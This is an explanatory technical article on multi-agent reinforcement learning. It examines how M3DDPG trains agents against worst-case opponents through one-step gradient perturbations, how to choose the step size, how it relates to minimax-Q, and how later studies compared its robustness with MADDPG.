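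A further limit is the lack of memory. Amato shows that a critic that receives the state but not the history of observations can be badly wrong when agents observe only part of the world. In his example, a tiger is behind one of two doors, and an agent can listen for it before opening one. Each sound is unreliable, so listening several times is worthwhile. But listening doesn't change the state, which is the tiger's true position, so a critic based on the state assigns no value to it, and the agent learns to open a door without listening first. The particle-world tasks don't reveal this problem because their observations contain most of what matters. Amato thinks it is easy to fix in MADDPG by giving both the actor and the critic the history.

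### MADDPG's standing in 2025 and 2026

For cooperative tasks, MAPPO (multi-agent proximal policy optimization) has largely replaced MADDPG. Its critic estimates the value of the situation from shared information, without taking the agents' actions as input. The actors sample actions from learned probabilities, and training raises the probability of actions that led to better results than the critic's estimate. Limiting how far these probabilities can move in one update keeps learning stable. MAPPO uses each batch of experience for a few updates and then discards it, so it avoids the old partner actions that accumulate in MADDPG's buffer. It also handles discrete actions without a Gumbel-Softmax.

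*The Surprising Effectiveness of PPO in Cooperative Multi-Agent Games* (Yu, Velu et al., 2021) established MAPPO by comparing it with MADDPG on three cooperative particle-world tasks. Both methods were tuned equally thoroughly and run with ten random seeds. MAPPO did about as well or better, and it beat MADDPG on cooperative communication, where MADDPG had its clearest success in 2017. A MAPPO variant in which each critic receives only its own agent's observation also matched or beat MADDPG. This weakens the 2017 explanation for DDPG's failure on cooperative communication, since agents can evidently learn to communicate without a centralized critic if the underlying algorithm is good enough.

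Benchmark rules can affect results as much as the algorithm does. In *Benchmarking Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning Algorithms in Cooperative Tasks*, Papoudakis, Schäfer and colleagues (2020) gave methods without a replay buffer, such as MAPPO, ten times as many samples as methods with one, such as MADDPG, reasoning that methods with a buffer can reuse their data. They also made two competitive particle-world tasks cooperative by having a frozen MADDPG policy control the opponent. Using a fixed opponent makes scores comparable, but rewards agents for adapting to that one opponent. Implementation details also matter. Jensen and Goppelsroeder's version of MADDPG earned more reward in predator-prey than the original code, mainly, they believe, because it starts with random exploration.

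By 2025 MADDPG was no longer a standard entry in cooperative benchmarks. *An Extended Benchmarking of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Papadopoulos, Kontogiannis et al., 2025) compared eleven well-known algorithms, chosen partly because recent work often used them as competitive baselines. They included MAPPO and COMA but not MADDPG. The September 2026 version of Amato's textbook describes MADDPG as no longer widely used and some form of MAPPO as the most widely used method with a centralized critic. In continuous control, MADDPG's original strength, *Diffusing to Coordinate* (2026) used HATD3 and HASAC as its state-of-the-art baselines on physical deception and cooperative navigation. HATD3 builds on TD3, a successor to DDPG, and updates the agents one at a time so that each update can account for the earlier ones.

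Researchers still use MADDPG as a point of comparison and as a base for new variants such as MADDPG-K. The comparisons in which newer methods outperformed it measured performance on cooperative tasks without disturbances, so they do not show which method produces more robust agents. In the large study by Li, Mao and colleagues, which method was more robust depended on the kind of disturbance.

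## How does M3DDPG train against a worst-case opponent?

M3DDPG keeps MADDPG's actors, centralized critics and replay buffer, but whereas MADDPG values an agent's actions assuming the other agents follow their policies, M3DDPG assumes they do whatever hurts the agent most. Li and colleagues define this worst case exactly, but it cannot be computed for a neural-network critic. They approximate it with Multi-Agent Adversarial Learning (MAAL), which shifts the other agents' actions by one gradient step.

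### The minimax objective

Agent i, with policy parameters $\theta_i$, tries to maximize

$$J_M(\theta_i) = \min_{a_{-i}^0,\, a_{-i}^1, \dots}\; \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_t \gamma^t\, r_i(s^t, a_i^t, a_{-i}^t)\Big|_{a_i^t = \mu_i(o_i^t)}\right]$$

M3DDPG's objective takes the minimum over the other agents' actions at every time step. Maximizing a minimum is strictly called "maximin", but Li and colleagues use the more familiar term "minimax".

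A harmful action may do its damage later, because each state depends on all the actions before it. When the prey slips behind an obstacle, the predators lose nothing at that moment but have a longer chase ahead. The minimax Q function accounts for this by applying the minimum again at every future step:

$$Q_{M,i}(s, a_i, a_{-i}) = r_i(s, a_i, a_{-i}) + \gamma\, \mathbb{E}_{s'}\left[\min_{a_{-i}'} Q_{M,i}(s', a_i', a_{-i}')\Big|_{a_i' = \mu_i(o_i')}\right]$$

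This is the ordinary recursive equation for Q with a minimum inserted. The two formulas agree only if the adversary can choose each action after observing the state. Such an adversary is stronger than one that has to plan its whole sequence of actions in advance.

The function takes the current actions as given and applies the worst case only from the next step onwards. M3DDPG can therefore learn from stored transitions, as MADDPG does, because the recorded reward and next state followed from the recorded actions. Unlike the pushes in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, M3DDPG's attacks change only the critic's inputs, so no agent has to carry out a harmful action in the environment. As a result, the critic has to estimate the value of actions that the other agents may seldom have tried.

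Small losses add up under this definition. If the worst shift reduces an agent's reward by 0.1 at every step and the discount factor is 0.95, the worst-case return over a long episode is lower by up to 0.1/(1 − 0.95) = 2.

### The changed critic target and actor gradient

Both of MADDPG's updates change. The critic's target value becomes

$$y = r_i + \gamma\, Q_{M,i}'(\mathbf{x}', a_i', a_{-i}'^{\star}), \qquad a_{-i}'^{\star} = \arg\min_{a_{-i}'} Q_{M,i}'(\mathbf{x}', a_i', a_{-i}')$$

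where agent i's own next action $a_i'$ still comes from its target actor. MADDPG would take the others' next actions from their target actors too. The critic's loss is still the squared difference between y and the critic's estimate for the stored actions.

The actor's gradient becomes

$$\nabla_{\theta_i} J_M = \mathbb{E}\left[\nabla_{a_i} Q_{M,i}(\mathbf{x}, a_i, a_{-i}^{\star})\big|_{a_i = \mu_i(o_i)}\;\nabla_{\theta_i}\mu_i(o_i)\right], \qquad a_{-i}^{\star} = \arg\min_{a_{-i}} Q_{M,i}(\mathbf{x}, a_i, a_{-i})$$

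so the actor learns a good reply to the most harmful actions instead of the recorded ones.

Each change covers something the other misses. If only the actor's update changed, an agent would guard against a hostile move now but judge its future as if everyone behaved normally afterwards. Changing only the critic's target would teach it to avoid situations in which others could hurt it later, but it would still be vulnerable to a hostile move now.

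The actor's gradient treats the adversarial actions as fixed when differentiating with respect to $\theta_i$. This is correct if the minimum is exact and unique, because by the envelope theorem the slope of a minimum is the same whether or not the minimizing action is allowed to adjust. There is no such guarantee when the minimum is approximate. Li and colleagues instead justify the formula by stating that none of the adversarial actions depend on $\theta_i$. That is not quite right, because the most harmful reply usually depends on agent i's action, which $\theta_i$ determines.

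### Why the exact minimum is out of reach

In the earlier hunting game, finding the worst case took one comparison because the partner could only surround or guard. With continuous actions, there are infinitely many possibilities, and the critic is a neural network whose output may rise and fall many times as the actions vary. So gradient descent can get stuck in a local minimum, where the actions are worse for the agent than nearby alternatives but not the worst overall.

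The program would also have to solve the minimization problem very often. In predator-prey with three predators and one prey, one round of training on a batch of 1,024 transitions would require 8,192 minimizations, one per transition for each of the four agents in each of the two updates. Li and colleagues considered running several steps of gradient descent for every update but rejected this because it would take too much computation.

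Another difficulty is that the objective puts no limit on the other agents' actions. Opponents with enough freedom could make all of the agent's choices equally bad, leaving it nothing to learn. *ROMAX* (Sun, Kim and How, 2021) restates M3DDPG's objective with the minimum taken over a bounded set of actions, such as those within a certain distance of the original ones. In MAAL, the size of the gradient step sets the limit.

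### Multi-Agent Adversarial Learning

MAAL treats the critic as linear near the other agents' current actions. If each agent j shifts its action by a small amount $\varepsilon_j$, then

$$Q_{M,i}(\mathbf{x}, a_i, a_{-i} + \varepsilon) \approx Q_{M,i}(\mathbf{x}, a_i, a_{-i}) + \sum_{j \neq i} \varepsilon_j \cdot \nabla_{a_j} Q_{M,i}(\mathbf{x}, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The estimate falls fastest when each action moves directly against its gradient, so MAAL uses the shift

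$$\hat{\varepsilon}_j = -\alpha_j\, \nabla_{a_j} Q_{M,i}(\mathbf{x}, a_i, a_{-i})$$

The coefficient $\alpha_j$ sets the perturbation size and may differ between agents. One backward pass through the critic gives the gradients for all the other agents, so each update needs only one extra gradient computation.

Agents collect experience exactly as in MADDPG. The program then updates agent i as follows.

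1. It draws a batch of transitions, and the target actors of all the agents choose the next actions.
2. It computes the gradient of agent i's target critic with respect to each of the other agents' next actions, and shifts those actions against it.
3. It computes y from the shifted actions and agent i's own unshifted action, and adjusts the critic to bring its estimate for the stored actions closer to y.
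4. It takes the other agents' actions from the stored transition, computes the gradient of the current critic with respect to them, and shifts them too.
5. It adjusts agent i's actor in the direction that raises the critic's estimate, given the shifted actions.

Step 2 shifts the actions that the others' target actors would choose, while step 4 shifts replayed actions, which may come from policies the other agents stopped using long ago and which also contain exploration noise. M3DDPG thus inherits MADDPG's stale replay problem, and the problem matters more here because the starting point determines which worst case the agent prepares for. Suppose an opponent used to choose −0.4 and now chooses 0, and higher values are worse for the agent. A shift of 0.5 from the current action would reach 0.5, but the same shift from the replayed action reaches only 0.1, so the actor prepares for a much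 milder attack than intended.

The published formula for step 2 seems to contain a misprint. Li and colleagues derive the shift using the gradient at the next state $\mathbf{x}'$, but their final formula for the target uses the gradient at the current state $\mathbf{x}$ with the next actions. The next state makes more sense, because y depends on how harmful the actions would be there. If the prey is to a predator's left in one state and to its right in the next, a gradient from the wrong state can point towards actions that help instead of harm. The error would matter less when successive states are similar, as they usually are in the particle world.

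In *SAJA*, Guo, Liu and Zhou (2025) wrote their own version of M3DDPG, which takes the gradient at the next state. It also differs from the original in using a single critic that produces a value for every agent, and in shifting all the next actions together in the target, including the agent's own. The agent therefore also prepares for errors in its own future actions, which the original objective does not cover. In the actor's update, the gradient for the shift uses the agent's own replayed action, so the imagined opponents react to what the agent did in the past rather than what it would do now. Results for this version are therefore only indirect evidence about the 2019 algorithm.

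### A worked example

Take a game with a single step and two agents, each of which chooses a number. Agent 1's critic has learned

$$Q(a_1, a_2) = 2a_1 - a_1^2 - a_1 a_2$$

and its opponent currently chooses $a_2 = 0$. Ordinary training maximizes $2a_1 - a_1^2$, so agent 1 settles at $a_1 = 1$ and earns 1.

MAAL next looks for a harmful change in $a_2$. The gradient of Q with respect to $a_2$ is $-a_1$, which is −1 at this point, so a higher $a_2$ hurts agent 1. A normalized step, one with a fixed length, of size 0.5 moves $a_2$ from 0 to 0.5, where agent 1 earns only 0.5. The actor's gradient at the shifted action is

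$$\frac{\partial Q}{\partial a_1} = 2 - 2a_1 - a_2 = 2 - 2 - 0.5 = -0.5$$

so agent 1 lowers its action. As long as $a_1$ is positive, the shift stays at 0.5, and training settles where $2 - 2a_1 - 0.5 = 0$, at $a_1 = 0.75$.

The new action raises agent 1's worst-case reward by 0.0625, from 0.5 to 0.5625. If the opponent stays at 0, the action lowers agent 1's reward by the same amount, from 1 to 0.9375.

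The balance changes with the perturbation size r. The table shows where training settles when the opponent's action may shift by at most r, and compares this with the ordinary agent, which always chooses 1.

| Shift r | Trained action $a_1$ | Nominal value | Worst-case value | Ordinary agent's worst-case value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.95 | 0.9975 | 0.9025 | 0.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.9375 | 0.5625 | 0.5 |
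| 1 | 0.5 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −1 |

The choice of limit matters a lot. At r = 2 the agent does nothing, because any positive action could lose reward. The unlimited minimum would give the same result. A shift of 0.1 changes the agent's behaviour very little.

The example suits MAAL better than most real critics would, because Q is linear in $a_2$ and the gradient step therefore finds the exact worst case within its range. If Q is curved in $a_2$, the step may miss a more harmful action. Sun and colleagues point out that the value after one step is then only an upper bound on the true minimum, and that an agent can raise this bound without improving its worst case.

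### Choosing the perturbation size

When α is zero, M3DDPG is identical to MADDPG. As α grows, the policy should become more robust, but the linear approximation gets worse, as it does with images. Li and colleagues warn that the agents may then fail to learn good policies.

A large step can even make an opponent less harmful. Suppose agent 1's value depends on the opponent's action as $(a_2 - 0.1)^2$, which is lowest at 0.1, and the opponent is at 0. Moving against the gradient correctly increases $a_2$, but a step of length 0.5 overshoots to 0.5, which raises agent 1's value from 0.01 to 0.16. Agent 1 would then train against a weaker opponent than the one it already faces.

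Multiplying the gradient by a fixed α causes a separate problem, because the length of the step depends on the critic's scale. In the worked example, the basic formula with α = 0.5 gives a shift of $0.5a_1$, and training settles at $a_1 = 0.8$. If all the rewards were ten times as large, the game would be strategically the same, but the gradient would also be ten times as large. The opponent would then shift by $5a_1$, and training would settle at about 0.29. A critic's gradients can change in this way during training, and Li and colleagues found that a fixed α could make learning very unstable.

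Their remedy is to fix the length of the shift:

$$\hat{\varepsilon}_j = -\alpha_j \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert}, \qquad g_j = \nabla_{a_j} Q_{M,i}(\mathbf{x}, a_i, a_{-i})$$

This is the normalized step from the worked example. The gradient now supplies only the direction, so multiplying the rewards by ten changes nothing.

Li and colleagues credit this formula to Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy's paper on image classifiers, *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014), but that paper uses the sign of each component of the gradient instead. In the earlier two-pixel example, the sign rule would change the shift from (0.06, −0.08) to (0.1, −0.1). For a linear function, M3DDPG's rule gives the worst case when the total length of the shift is limited, and the sign rule gives the worst case when the limit applies to each component separately.

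Such crude steps can badly mislead image classifiers. In one test, a network misclassified 89.4% of the shifted images, with an average confidence of 97.6%. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* takes this as evidence that neural networks behave almost linearly, which would also support MAAL. However, the test used a trained classifier and images with known labels, whereas M3DDPG applies the step to a critic that is still learning and whose gradients may be wrong.

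The fixed length did not always prevent instability either. Li and colleagues suspect that the cause was the changing size of the actions. Images have a fairly stable overall magnitude, but an agent may act forcefully at one moment and barely move at the next. With α = 0.1, the shift changes an action of length 1 by 10%. The same shift is twice as long as an action of length 0.05 and can reverse its direction. They therefore offer a third version, which scales the shift to the action:

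$$\hat{\varepsilon}_j = -\alpha_j \lVert a_j \rVert \frac{g_j}{\lVert g_j \rVert}$$

Action scaling protects training from unrealistically large shifts. The small action in the example now shifts by only 0.005. But an opponent that stands still gets no perturbation at all, so agents are unprepared for a passive opponent that suddenly becomes active. In the worked example, where $a_2 = 0$, the agent would settle at $a_1 = 1$, as in ordinary training.

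Experimenters find α by trial. Li and colleagues tried 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001, but don't state which value or which version of the formula they used for each task. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* (2023) tuned the step size for its own implementation between 0.00001 and 0.01 in each setting. Guo and colleagues multiplied the unnormalized gradient by 0.001. These numbers are not directly comparable, because without normalization the shift also depends on the gradient.

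Some of these shifts may be too small to have much effect. Guo and colleagues' agents explored with random noise that had a standard deviation of 0.1. Unless the critic's gradients were large, a step size of 0.001 moved the replayed actions much less than this noise did. Sun and colleagues say that M3DDPG's performance is highly sensitive to the step size, α, and that α is hard to tune. A poor result for M3DDPG in a later comparison may therefore come from a badly chosen α rather than from the minimax objective.

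### Teammates as adversaries

Under the minimax objective, each agent trains as if every other agent were hostile. A predator chasing prey, for example, trains as if the other predators were working with the prey against it. Li and colleagues write that ideally only competitors need perturbations, but they observed that adding smaller perturbations to teammates further improved the learned policies. They give no figures for the size of this improvement. M3DDPG's software accordingly has separate perturbation settings for competitors and collaborators.

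They don't explain this, but overfitting to partners is a likely reason. Matiisen and colleagues' agents failed in cooperative navigation because each relied on its partners to take particular landmarks. An agent has less reason to rely on its partners' exact behaviour if that behaviour changes a little during training.

Small shifts cannot produce the cautious behaviour that a full worst case would. Suppose the partner in the hunting game can choose any number w from 0 (guarding) to 1 (surrounding), with payoffs changing linearly in between. The agent then earns 10w by surrounding and 5 + w by guarding.

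Suppose the partner surrounds, so w = 1, and training shifts w by 0.1 in the harmful direction. Surrounding still earns 9 and guarding earns 5.9, so the predator keeps surrounding. It switches to guarding only if the shift exceeds 4/9. With any smaller shift, the predator learns the same action as in ordinary training and still earns nothing with a partner that always guards. Li and colleagues acknowledge more generally that agents trained with one-step shifts may behave poorly against opponents with drastically different strategies.

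A shared reward makes the direction of the shift unreliable as well. Well-trained teammates already choose actions close to the best for the team, where the critic's gradient is nearly zero. In the earlier box example, where $Q_1 = -(a_1 + a_2 - 1)^2$, the basic formula gives no shift when the forces add up to exactly 1. At a total of 1.01, with α = 0.1, it adds only 0.002 to agent 2's force. The fixed-length version adds 0.1 at that total but subtracts 0.1 at a total of 0.99. Tiny errors in the critic can therefore reverse the direction in which agent 1 has to adapt.

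The number of agents also affects how pessimistic training is. Under the linear approximation, the fixed-length version lowers the critic's estimate by

$$\sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j \lVert g_j \rVert$$

which grows as more agents join in, if each has a similar influence on the outcome. An α that is mild with one opponent may be severe with five, because the formula assumes that all five coordinate their worst moves against the same agent.

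### What the imagined opponents know and want

The imagined opponents also act on more information than real ones have. In physical deception, the adversary cannot observe which landmark is the target and has to infer it, but the centralized critic's inputs identify the target. When M3DDPG shifts the adversary's action to lower the agents' return, it can therefore push the adversary towards the target. Training against this better-informed adversary may reduce the reward for deception.

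Real opponents also have their own goals. In a zero-sum game, the action that hurts the agent most is also best for its opponent, so the worst case is a reasonable prediction of what a strong opponent will do. Most tasks in the particle world are not zero-sum, so an opponent might have to sacrifice its own reward to do the most damage. The minimax objective then protects against sabotage more than against competent play. This is still a coherent goal, but an agent may give up reward for protection it seldom needs.

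### Matching pennies and the loss of random play

M3DDPG's actor is deterministic, and the algorithm minimizes over the opponents' actions after the actor has chosen its own. The imagined opponents therefore always respond to the agent's exact action, which in some games makes the worst case far worse than it has to be.

In matching pennies, two players each choose heads or tails at the same time. The agent gains 1 if the choices match and loses 1 if they don't. If the agent always makes the same choice, an opponent that knows this picks the opposite, so a deterministic agent's best worst-case value is −1. An agent that picks heads or tails with equal probability averages 0 whatever the opponent does, because the opponent may know the probabilities but not the outcome. Game theorists call such a random rule a mixed strategy.

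The same can happen with continuous actions. Suppose an agent and its opponent each choose a position between −1 and 1, and the agent earns $(a_1 - a_2)^2$, so it does better farther from the opponent. If the agent's position is predictable, the opponent can choose the same position and reduce the agent's payoff to 0. If the agent picks −1 or 1 with equal probability, it averages $1 + a_2^2$, which is at least 1 whatever the opponent chooses. Randomizing brings no benefit in the worked example above because the agent's value is concave in its own action, so taking the average action is at least as good.

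Littman (1994), in *Markov games as a framework for multi-agent reinforcement learning*, solved this problem for two-player zero-sum games with an algorithm called minimax-Q. It stores a value Q(s, a, o) for every state s, action a and opponent's action o. The value of a state is

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi}\; \min_{o}\; \sum_a \pi(a)\, Q(s, a, o)$$

where π assigns a probability to each action. The agent optimizes these probabilities, and the minimum applies to the average over them, so the opponent cannot react to the action that chance selects. After a transition with reward r to state s′, the program updates

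$$Q(s, a, o) \leftarrow (1 - \beta)\, Q(s, a, o) + \beta\,\big(r + \gamma V(s')\big)$$

with a learning rate β that shrinks over time. Finding the best probabilities is a linear program, a type of optimization problem with standard methods of solution. In rock, paper, scissors, the program looks for the largest V that satisfies

$$\pi_{\text{paper}} - \pi_{\text{scissors}} \ge V, \qquad \pi_{\text{scissors}} - \pi_{\text{rock}} \ge V, \qquad \pi_{\text{rock}} - \pi_{\text{paper}} \ge V$$

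with one condition for each of the opponent's choices and probabilities that add up to 1. The answer is V = 0 with a probability of 1/3 for each action.

Littman tested minimax-Q on a simple version of soccer, in which two players move at the same time on a 4-by-5 grid. A player with the ball loses it by trying to enter the other's square, so a defender can block any attacker whose next move it can predict. Littman trained two policies with minimax-Q and two with ordinary Q-learning, each for a million steps. In each pair, one policy trained against a random opponent and the other against a learner using the same algorithm. He then froze all four policies and tested each against a hand-built player and against an opponent trained to beat it.

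| Method | Training opponent | Wins against hand-built player | Wins against trained attacker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimax-Q | Random | 48.1% | 35.0% |
| Minimax-Q | Minimax-Q | 53.7% | 37.5% |
| Q-learning | Random | 26.1% | 0.0% |
| Q-learning | Q-learning | 76.3% | 0.0% |

The policy that did best against the hand-built player never won against the attacker trained to beat it. Littman attributes its earlier success to luck, since its defence happened to be perfect against the hand-built player. Both Q-learning policies failed against trained attackers largely because they were deterministic, and every deterministic attack in this game has a perfect defence. In theory, the minimax-Q policies should have won half their games against any opponent. They won fewer, which shows that a million steps were not enough for them to reach the optimal policy.

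Minimax-Q needs a list of every action and solves a linear program at each learning step, so it cannot handle the continuous actions and large networks for which M3DDPG was designed. However, minimax-Q has a stronger theoretical basis. In *A Retrospective for "Markov games that people play"*, Littman recalls that he could not at first prove that it converges to the right values, but later did so with Csaba Szepesvári. Li and colleagues give no such proof for M3DDPG. Littman also doubts that games that are not zero-sum, which include most of M3DDPG's test tasks, can be solved in a meaningful way.

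Littman's retrospective discusses the objection that an agent that keeps learning may not need random play, because it can change its behaviour whenever an opponent starts to exploit a habit. He accepts that this works in some settings but still considers it reasonable to want a policy that holds up after learning stops. This concern applies to M3DDPG's agents, whose policies stay fixed after training. A small α limits how far the imagined opponents can exploit a predictable action during training, but it does not limit a real opponent that studies the fixed policy afterwards.

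## Do M3DDPG agents cope better than MADDPG agents?

In the paper that introduced M3DDPG, its agents did better than MADDPG agents on every task. Other researchers who repeated the comparison found that M3DDPG did better in some tests, about the same in others and worse in a purely cooperative one.

### The 2019 experiments

Li and colleagues trained both methods on the four particle-world tasks that involve conflict: covert communication, keep-away, physical deception and predator-prey. In their versions, one adversary faces a team of two, except in predator-prey, where the prey is the adversary and faces a team of three predators. They tested every pairing on the same 2,500 layouts of landmarks and starting positions. They chose M3DDPG's perturbation size α from 0.1, 0.01 and 0.001.

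The first test was cross-play, in which each method's team faced each method's adversary, giving four pairings per task. On every task, the team's score was highest when M3DDPG agents faced a MADDPG adversary and lowest when MADDPG agents faced an M3DDPG adversary. M3DDPG teams therefore scored higher than MADDPG teams against both adversaries.

For the second test, Li and colleagues froze the trained teams and used DDPG to train a new adversary from scratch against each one. A single-agent algorithm like DDPG is enough here because the team doesn't change while the adversary learns. Most of these tasks are not zero-sum, so they replaced the adversary's usual reward with the negative of the team's reward. M3DDPG teams received more reward than MADDPG teams on all four tasks.

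The tasks differ in how much an attacker can achieve. Li and colleagues note that in covert communication the attacker has no access to the key, so breaking the code is very hard. In physical deception, a clever attacker may work out which landmark is the target from the team's first moves, and the frozen team cannot adapt.

### What cross-play can establish

Cross-play scores reflect both how well a team plays and how well it copes with an unfamiliar opponent. Suppose a team's score is its skill minus the adversary's skill, so familiarity has no effect. If the M3DDPG and MADDPG teams have skills of 6 and 5, and the adversaries have skills of 3 and 2, the scores are as follows.

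| | MADDPG adversary | M3DDPG adversary |
|---|---|---|
| **MADDPG team** | 3 | 2 |
| **M3DDPG team** | 4 | 3 |

These invented scores have the same highest and lowest pairings as the 2019 results. Yet both teams lose exactly one point when the stronger adversary replaces the weaker one, so neither is more robust. If M3DDPG teams lost less than MADDPG teams from the same change of adversary, that would be evidence that they are more robust.

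A method can win at cross-play without adversarial training. *Reducing Overestimation Bias in Multi-Agent Domains Using Double Centralized Critics* (2019) introduced MATD3, which gives each MADDPG agent two centralized critics to reduce overestimation of its returns. In 20 trials per pairing, MATD3 outperformed MADDPG in keep-away, physical deception and predator-prey, three of the four tasks on which M3DDPG won. MADDPG did better in covert communication, so M3DDPG's win there is harder to attribute to generally better learning.

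The opponents in the 2019 cross-play may also have been familiar to each other. As with the 2017 MADDPG results, it is unclear whether the two sides of a mixed pair trained together. M3DDPG's software allows this, since the user can choose a different algorithm for each side of the same training run.

### What a trained attacker can establish

A trained attacker comes closer to the worst case because it searches for the weaknesses of one particular team. If $J(\mu, b)$ is the return of a frozen team μ against an attacker with policy b, then

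$$J(\mu, b) \;\ge\; \min_{b'} J(\mu, b')$$

for every b. The measured return is therefore an upper limit on the team's true worst case, and it is close to the worst case only if the attacker has learned well.

A comparison can mislead if an attacker fails to find a team's worst case. Suppose one team's worst case is a return of 2 and its attacker finds it, while another team's worst case is 1 but its attacker only lowers the return to 3. The second team would look more robust even though its worst case is lower. Training several attackers from different starting points, perhaps with different algorithms, and keeping the most damaging one would reduce this risk. Li and colleagues describe only DDPG attackers.

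Their plots show the team's reward as the attacker trains. The attacker starts from scratch, so each curve begins with the team's reward against an untrained opponent, which is not its nominal performance. The curves show which team earns more reward under attack, the quantity the minimax objective is meant to raise. They do not show how much reward each team lost compared with play against its original adversary.

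This is still the stronger of the two tests. Littman's soccer experiment showed how much their results can differ: the policy with the most wins against a hand-built player never won against an attacker trained to beat it. M3DDPG passed both tests on all four tasks, which is stronger evidence than passing either one alone.

### Gaps in the 2019 evidence

It is hard to judge how large M3DDPG's advantage is, because Li and colleagues give no table of rewards. They show the cross-play results as bars rescaled to between 0 and 1, and the attack results as curves. Rescaling can make a small difference look large, as it did for MADDPG's ensembles in keep-away.

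The text also does not give the number of training runs, or seeds, behind each result. Playing 2,500 layouts removes most of the luck in starting positions, but a method's score may still reflect one lucky training run. The search over α adds to this problem, because Li and colleagues do not say how they measured which value was best. If three settings were equally good and training runs varied only by chance, the best of the three would score about 0.85 standard deviations above the average. MADDPG has no α to tune, so it may have had fewer chances at a lucky score.

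The M3DDPG experiments lack two useful comparisons. The only baseline is MADDPG without policy ensembles, which were the existing remedy for overfitting to opponents. M3DDPG is also not compared with a version that shifts the other agents' actions by the same amount in random directions, so the benefit might come from variety in training rather than from the harmful direction of the shifts. *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Adversarial Regularization* includes such a control for its own method, replacing the adversarial shifts with Gaussian noise.

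Each task has only one adversary, so the experiments do not show how M3DDPG agents cope with several opponents that change together. The attack test also keeps teammates unchanged, although M3DDPG trains agents against shifts in teammates' actions too.

Li and colleagues suggest that their agents may be weak against drastically different opponents because the single gradient step lets an agent explore only "locally worst" situations during training. They suggest spending more computation on the minimization. Neither test measured how much the opponents' behaviour differed from what the agents had met in training.

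### Re-runs with changed opponents

Sun and colleagues repeated both kinds of test in 2021 while evaluating their own method, ROMAX. For cross-play, they summed each method's scores over both roles and all opponents. M3DDPG scored higher than MADDPG in predator-prey (−1.533 against −2.187) but slightly lower in physical deception (−1.552 against −1.463).

In physical deception, MADDPG teams earned 0.482 per step against MADDPG adversaries and 0.225 against M3DDPG adversaries. M3DDPG teams earned 0.467 against M3DDPG adversaries and 0.248 against MADDPG adversaries. Facing the other method's adversaries therefore reduced the reward by 53% for MADDPG teams and 47% for M3DDPG teams, a difference only slightly larger than the measurement error. In the 2019 experiments, by contrast, M3DDPG teams had their best result against MADDPG adversaries.

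Sun and colleagues tested attacks in predator-prey. They froze the prey and used MADDPG to train three new predators to exploit it, with three seeds. MADDPG and M3DDPG prey performed about the same. The 2019 result came from the reverse setup, in which a single prey attacked frozen predators, so the two results do not directly contradict each other, but M3DDPG's advantage did not extend to this closely related case.

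In *Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning with Adaptive Policies*, Wang and Wu used the released code for MADDPG and M3DDPG and ran 10,000 test episodes per task. They varied the wind or the agents' speeds as well as the opponents, and changed M3DDPG's objective so that it also assumed the worst-case wind or speeds. MADDPG and M3DDPG each played against Wang and Wu's own method, PAMADDPG, rather than each other. PAMADDPG trains several policies per agent and selects one during play.

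In keep-away, PAMADDPG did better against MADDPG than against M3DDPG, which suggests that M3DDPG was the harder opponent. In predator-prey, it did better against M3DDPG. Wang and Wu attribute this to predator-prey being more competitive and so suiting M3DDPG's worst-case training, but that would predict the opposite result. In cooperative navigation, which has no opponents, M3DDPG scored lowest of the three methods. Wang and Wu attribute this to its unrealistic assumption that teammates are hostile. They too give their test results only as rescaled bars. The added worst case over wind and speed may also have made their M3DDPG more pessimistic than the original.

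### A re-run with attacked actions

The most recent numbers come from Guo and colleagues, who attacked teams of three predators in 2025. One of their attacks changes only actions, not observations. It follows the critic's gradient for 20 small steps to change the actions of randomly chosen predators by up to 0.05 per component. Their version of M3DDPG trains against a similar attack, because it shifts all the agents' actions together in each update. Rewards are averages over 2,500 episodes.

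| Predators attacked | MADDPG reward | MADDPG loss | M3DDPG reward | M3DDPG loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 134.59 | | 136.30 | |
| One | 130.08 | 3.4% | 132.94 | 2.5% |
| Two | 128.85 | 4.3% | 133.14 | 2.3% |
| All three | 129.74 | 3.6% | 129.45 | 5.0% |

M3DDPG lost less reward than MADDPG when the attack hit one or two predators and more when it hit all three. The standard deviation of rewards between episodes was about 70, so each average is uncertain by about 1.4, and chance could easily account for all three differences. In one test with random noise, the M3DDPG team scored 138.81, more than with no disturbance. When Guo and colleagues attacked observations and actions together, all three predators lost 5.4% with MADDPG and 6.6% with M3DDPG. *What is the Solution for State-Adversarial Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning?* (2022) points out that M3DDPG's training does not cover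 false observations.

The experiment has two limitations. Guo and colleagues kept only defended teams whose undisturbed reward was comparable to or higher than that of the undefended teams, so M3DDPG's slightly higher starting score is not evidence that it gains robustness without losing undisturbed reward. The attack also relies on the victims' own critic. Guo and colleagues suggest that better-trained defended teams give the attacker more accurate gradients, so attacks of the same size may differ in strength. A separately trained attacker would not have this problem.

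Not all applied studies compare M3DDPG with MADDPG. Zhang, Ding and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-UAV pursuit-evasion gaming based on PSO-M3DDPG schemes*, trained simulated drones to pursue two others that flew straight, followed a curve or actively evaded them. They compared M3DDPG with their own extension of it, which learned faster and earned more reward, but not with MADDPG. The test flights used the same three kinds of movement as training, so they provide little evidence of how the drones would cope with unfamiliar opponents.

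### Could the step size explain the disagreement?

Sun and colleagues suspect that their M3DDPG agents did no better than MADDPG agents in two tests because α was badly chosen. They infer that a value tuned for one task may not suit another, but they did not check this by varying α. The same explanation could apply to Guo and colleagues' results, since M3DDPG trains almost exactly like MADDPG when the shifts are very small.

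According to *Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023), M3DDPG's defence is too weak when the shifts are small and too conservative when they are large, and it failed against worst-case attackers at test time. In *Byzantine Robust Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning as a Bayesian Game* (2023), large shifts kept M3DDPG from converging in fully cooperative tasks. Tuning matters for other algorithms too. Li, Mao and colleagues write that the choice of such settings can matter more than the choice of algorithm.

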